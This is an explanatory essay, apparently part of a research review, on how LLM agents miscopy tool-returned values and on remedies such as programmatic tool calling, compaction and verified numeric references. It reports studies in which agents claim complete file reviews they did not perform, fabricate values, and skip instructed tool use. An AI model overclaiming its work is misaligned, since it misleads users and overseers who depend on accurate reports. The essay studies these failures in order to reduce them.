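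The agent is still arguably responsible for what it reports. A user who reads "37.28 litres per minute" will assume that the number came from the meter, and can't tell from the wording that the agent retyped it without looking back. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats unverified claims as a form of "bullshit", Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The label fits an agent that never looked up the reading better than one that looked it up and then miscopied it. But an agent that could have rechecked the number and didn't has also given the user more assurance than it had grounds for.

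The problem is clearer when an agent says it has checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define overclaiming as an agent reporting an action or level of completion that its own record contradicts, regardless of intent. They asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the context window. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in just over half of those it explicitly claimed a complete review.

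By this standard, a wrong flow rate alone isn't an overclaim, because it isn't a claim about what the agent did. But a statement in the report that the agent checked all its readings against the database is an overclaim if the record contains no such check, even if every number is right.

Telling agents to be honest may do little to prevent copying mistakes. When Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report missing data and never invent values, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. In runs with incomplete data, they rose from 38% to 40%, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. An agent that miscopies a value without noticing is in much the same position.

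## Ways to prevent the error

No published study appears to have counted carry-forward errors with and without a remedy. Researchers have measured success on whole tasks, or how often models make related mistakes, and a method can improve these results without reducing carry-forward errors. The case for each method therefore depends on how it works and at which stage between the tool and the report it could stop a wrong value.

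### Putting the evidence next to the question

In Karim and colleagues' checkpointing experiment, restating a value shortly before the model needed it often restored the right answer, but the researchers supplied the restatement. Du and colleagues tested a method in which the model restates the information itself. The software first prompts the model to recite everything relevant from a long text, then builds a new, short prompt from the recitation and the problem. The model solves the problem from this prompt without seeing the long text again.

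The method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays inserted into them. It also added 5.6 points when there was no filler, so not all of the gain came from shortening the text. The gains were much smaller for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark. The largest was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the method added 2.2 points on one task and nothing on the other.

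This method can still fail because the model may miscopy a value when it recites it. If the model recites P-14's flow rate as 37.28, the second prompt won't include the correct value, 37.82, to check it against. Du and colleagues say that the method depends on accurate retrieval, and they left out the open models' RULER results because failed retrieval had made those models perform worse than the baseline. A harness could reduce the risk by searching the original text for each recited line and rejecting any line without an exact match.

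Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, avoid the problem by having software copy the retrieved text. Their agent answers questions by reading paragraphs one at a time. The software saves every sentence the agent reads, and the model can cite these sentences but can't change them. The model also keeps a list of its conclusions and a list of what it still has to find out. When the agent stops reading, the software sets aside both lists and any answer the model has proposed. The same model, in a new call, then answers using only the question and the saved sentences.

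In one question, the agent must name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. According to the paragraphs, his mother was Eleanor de Bohun, who had a sister called Mary. In an illustrative run, the agent read both facts and still proposed a wrong answer, but the fresh call correctly answered Mary. With Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes itself feedback and tries again, the agent named Humphrey's mother as the aunt in all five attempts.

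Diehl and Lim tested two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on three sets of 1,000 questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. Their method beat a plain agent by 8 to 33 points, or by 4 to 31 counting only questions where both gave readable answers. An experiment in which agents searched 5.23 million Wikipedia introductions tested the final call more directly. Answers from the final call scored higher than those the agents had submitted while searching, by 21.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 for Haiku. Part of this difference may come from runs in which the agent ran out of turns, since the final call produces an answer even then.

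For an agent that checks pumps, this design would keep the report from picking up an incorrect 37.28 from the agent's notes. But the final call still has to write the number itself and could still get it wrong. In the main tests the agent read at most six paragraphs, whereas the saved output of several hundred tool calls would be a long context.

### Letting a program carry the value

With programmatic tool calling, the model writes code that calls the tools and passes their results on, so it doesn't have to retype them. Anthropic's documentation describes how this works for Claude:

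1. The developer marks a tool, such as a database query, as one that code may call.
2. Claude writes a Python program that calls the tool as a function. The program can call several tools and process their results.
3. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. When it reaches the tool call, it waits while the developer's software runs the query and sends back the result.
4. The program continues with the result in a variable, and Claude receives only what the program outputs.

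For the factory task, suppose that the database returns each vibration reading together with the machine's permitted range. The program might look like this:

```python
rows = query_database(sql)
bad = [r for r in rows if not r["min"] <= r["vibration"] <= r["max"]]
save_csv("anomalies.csv", bad)
print(len(bad), "rows saved")
```

The model types the names of fields and files but no readings. M006's reading of 1.61 goes straight from the database into the comparison, and the model may never see it. A carry-forward error can't occur here because the model never restates the value.

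Other errors can still occur. If the program compares the wrong column with the limits, every row will be wrong, which does more damage than one miscopied digit but is easier to find by testing. And if the program prints the readings and the model then quotes them to the user, the model can still miscopy them.

*LOCA-bench* provides some evidence on how well this works. Zeng and colleagues compared this strategy with five others in environments of 128,000 tokens. Three of the others delete or condense text: one clears old tool results, one clears old reasoning, and one uses compaction. The fourth ("context awareness") tells the model after each tool call how much room is left in its context, and the fifth (a "memory tool") lets the model keep notes in files. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

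| Strategy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Context awareness | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Memory tool | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, so a difference of 1.3 points is a single run. GPT-5.2's gain from programmatic tool calling, from 38.7% to 49.3%, is eight runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. But the other models improved too, so chance is a less likely explanation. Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with fewer strategies because of the cost. It went from 34.0% to 40.0% with their version of programmatic tool calling and to 49.3% with Anthropic's,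 which they suspect is closer to the set-up in which Claude was trained.

The table measures whether agents completed tasks, and the improvement may have little to do with copying. Zeng and colleagues suggest two other reasons for it: long tool outputs stay out of the context, and code makes it easy to be systematic, for example by going through every page of a shop's catalogue. The second would help the agent that stopped after 100 products, even though it hadn't misquoted anything. These reasons could also explain why Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy barely fell in larger environments when programs kept tool results in variables.

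Like *LOCA-bench*, *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) provides evidence that models do better when a program holds the data. It compares copying a program's data into the prompt as text with letting the model query the original data as needed. In a case study with a graph, copying generally led to lower accuracy.

### Shortening the context

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, strategies that delete or condense text mostly changed the result by only one or two runs out of 75, although removing text should help if long contexts make misstatements more likely. The exception was clearing Gemini's old reasoning, which improved the result by five runs.

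This was a weak test for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Clearing and compaction began only when their context reached 200,000 tokens, but without any strategy their trajectories averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so many runs probably never reached that point. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a threshold of 100,000 tokens and an average trajectory of 191,000, so it must have reached the threshold far more often, but it still gained at most two runs.

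The memory tool helped the stronger models more, adding four passes for GPT-5.2 and seven for Gemini, while DeepSeek had two fewer passes with it. It may not reliably prevent carry-forward errors because the model writes the notes itself. An accurate note gives the agent a nearby copy of the reading, but if the model miscopies the value, the error can remain in the notes after the tool output that would have revealed it is gone.

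Deleting old tool results has a similar drawback, because a wrong 37.28 in the model's reasoning may become the only figure the agent has. Some harnesses at least show that a result has been removed. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that keeps the name and arguments of the old tool call in the context, with a placeholder marking the result as cleared by the harness. An agent that needs the reading can then see which call to repeat.

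### How compaction loses values

*Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long runs, which many systems trigger well before the context is full. It can fail in a way that no later reasoning can repair. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because a summary is shorter than what it replaces, there are different histories for which

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

*KVMem* (2026) shows that a model can't recover a lost detail from a summary alone, because different histories can have the same summary. Suppose pump P-14's flow reading is 37.82 in one history and 37.28 in another, and both summaries say only that all pumps ran normally. If the user then asks for P-14's exact flow, the agent has to query the database again or guess.

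The model also has to write the summary before it knows what it will need, which is why *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls a summary a prediction about the session's future needs. An exact flow rate may look unimportant until someone asks about it. Each further compaction works from the previous summary and, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, can only discard more. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that specific numbers are among the first details lost, because a summary keeps the general pattern.

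A wrong number in a summary is more dangerous than a missing one, because the agent has a reason to look up a missing flow rate but no reason to check an incorrect value of 37.28. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that summarising can introduce new errors, which the agent can't detect from the compacted context alone.

Current models lose fewer values than these arguments might suggest. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on questions about data in files, databases and documents. After every step, their form of compaction replaces the history with a short working memory, with a place for computed values and the evidence for them. On one benchmark of business questions, most models still had 92% to 100% of their computed values after every rewrite of this memory.

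If each rewrite of an agent's memory lost 8% of the values at random, only about 43% (0.92¹⁰) would survive ten rewrites. But Sourati and colleagues sorted the models into three groups and found that compaction changed each group's average accuracy by no more than two points. The agents in that study could go back to the data. Their memory format also included an instruction to record values, so a free-form summary might preserve fewer.

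Compaction also made some agents check too much. On the business questions, GPT-5.5 made 100 or more model calls in 42% of runs with compaction and in none without it. In one task, it recorded its answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it. When GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 repeated actions, they were mostly rechecking a value that was still in memory.

Salle and colleagues argue that many benchmarks hide the harm compaction does because agents can reread their own files. They tested compaction with frontier models in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. In one benchmark, the instructions contain three rules against cheating that appear only in the context. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing by the tenth. If a summary omits a pump reading, the agent can fetch it again from a database, but not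 from a live meter that keeps no records.

Saving the full history to a file before compacting and telling the agent where it is helps only if the agent has a reason to consult the file. Salle and colleagues tried this and found no improvement over an ordinary summary. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, but the test used only three papers with two runs of each, so the drop could easily be chance.

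### Tying each number to its source

Even an agent that keeps its data in variables eventually has to report to someone, and the report is text. One solution is for the model to name the value it wants and let software fill it in. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had models write sentences in which references to fields stand in for the data. For the pump, the model would write something like this:

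```
At 09:40, P-14 was running at {{ P14.flow_0940 }} litres per minute.
```

A parser then replaces the reference with 37.82. The model can't transpose the digits because it never writes them. References can also contain calculations, such as the sum of two fields, so the software does that arithmetic.

This method prevents errors in the digits, but the model can still choose the wrong field. Wrong choices were rare even with older models. In 20 basketball reports per model, people judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be correct. If 99.5% of references are correct and errors are independent, a report with 100 references has about a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong one.

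Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tried adding the references afterwards, by searching finished reports for values that match a field. Only 35% to 46% of those links were correct, because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number. Recording where a number comes from while writing it is much easier than working it out later.

The drawbacks were modest. Up to 4% of outputs contained a reference that the parser couldn't fill in, and the basketball reports scored somewhat lower than ordinary ones on similarity to human-written reports, though short biographies were about as good. People took 20% less time on average to check texts with linked references. However, the method doesn't stop a model from writing a number directly, so a harness would have to look for digits outside the references.

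Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes letting the model type each number and having software check it before the user sees it. When a tool returns data, each value comes with an identifier and a record of what it measures, for which entity, at what time and in what unit. The software stores these records, which Solatorio calls claims, directly from the tool's output. The model puts each number in its answer inside a tag with the matching identifier. The program that displays the answer looks up the claim and compares its value with the number in the tag. It marks numbers that pass as verified and shows any others unmarked or with a warning.

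In Solatorio's example, a World Bank database lists the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. If the rule requires exact equality, the display adds a warning. Developers can choose looser rules that allow rounding, different units of scale, or a margin of error when the text includes a word such as "about".

The rounding rule is looser than it should be. It accepts a displayed value v when

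round(v) = round(v*)

where v* is the value in the claim. If the rule rounds to whole numbers, a model that writes 38.4 for P-14 passes, because 38.4 and 37.82 both round to 38. Requiring v = round(v*) would accept 38 and reject 38.4.

Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a claim under the chosen rule. But the check doesn't cover the words around the number. If the model writes that P-14 was running at 35.10, but 35.10 is P-15's value and the model tags it with P-15's identifier, the number still gets the mark. A user who opens the details would see which pump the value belongs to. The protocol also doesn't yet cover derived figures, such as a fall of 2.72 between two readings. It depends on the model to add the tags, and Solatorio reports only that early experiments suggest models do this reasonably often.

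Both methods protect only the numbers that a reader sees, so an error in the agent's reasoning can go unnoticed. If the agent wrongly recalls P-14's flow as 40 while deciding what to recommend, and reports only that the pump needs no service, the report contains no number to fill in or check. Catching this error would require a monitor that compares the agent's values with tool output during the run, or code that uses the original data to make the comparison behind the recommendation.

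### Telling the model not to make things up

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and many developers already tell models to answer only from the text they have. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of such an instruction. They inserted invented facts into novels by Balzac and asked four models questions about them, with and without an instruction to say they don't know if the answer isn't in the text. The table shows the scores without and with the instruction, averaged over all text lengths. "Avoiding fabrication" is 100 if the model never makes anything up.

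| Model | Finding stated facts | Drawing inferences | Avoiding fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |

The instruction made ChatGPT-5-mini fabricate much less, but the model also began to say it didn't know facts that were in the text. Its scores suffered most when the text filled its context window. Its score for finding facts then fell from 89% to 72% and its score for inferences from 88% to 68%, although these figures come from only ten quizzes each. DeepSeek improved a little with almost no drawback, and the other two models barely changed.

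An agent that makes a carry-forward error has already found the value and stated it correctly, so an instruction about missing information gives it no reason to hesitate. The instruction could help only if the harness has removed the reading and the agent, which would otherwise guess, notices that the reading is gone.

A more specific instruction, such as telling the agent to query the database again before reporting a number, seems more promising, but models may not follow it. Sourati and colleagues instructed their agents to compute values by running code on the data, but GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tool, and GPT-5.4 did so for 24%.

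### Training models to be consistent

Some researchers have tried to train models to contradict themselves less. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, studied cases where a model gets a fact wrong while reasoning but answers correctly when asked about it separately. These cases made up nearly 70% of the hallucinations they found in two small Qwen models.

Their training method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares every step of one attempt with the other attempts. The model itself judges whether another attempt supports the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The reward for step k of attempt i is

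rᵢₖ = Σ αⱼ · sᵢₖⱼ, summed over the other attempts j

where s is the judgment and α is a weight, 0.8 if attempt j reached the right answer and 0.2 if it didn't. Steps that agree with successful attempts therefore earn the most. Training then shifts credit within each attempt towards the steps with higher rewards.

After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's errors about facts the model had learned fell from 22.8% of answers to 16.9%. But the errors that Hu and colleagues call "context conflict", which sound closer to carry-forward errors, rose from 7.1% to 7.7%. That rise is probably noise, because when they had a different model classify the same answers from before training, it put 10.2% in that category instead of 7.1%. Still, there is no sign that the training helped with this kind of error.

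The result makes sense given what the method rewards. The method compares one attempt with another, which works for facts the model learned in training because most attempts will get them right. It doesn't compare a step with an observation earlier in the same attempt. Training the model directly on copying may be more relevant. In experiments by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, such training made Qwen3-8B better at copying random strings.

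Training against carry-forward errors would mean penalising a model whenever it misstates a value that a tool returned, even when the run succeeds. *LOCA-bench* and similar environments would make this feasible, because the program that generates the data could also check each restatement, including whether the value is attached to the right item.
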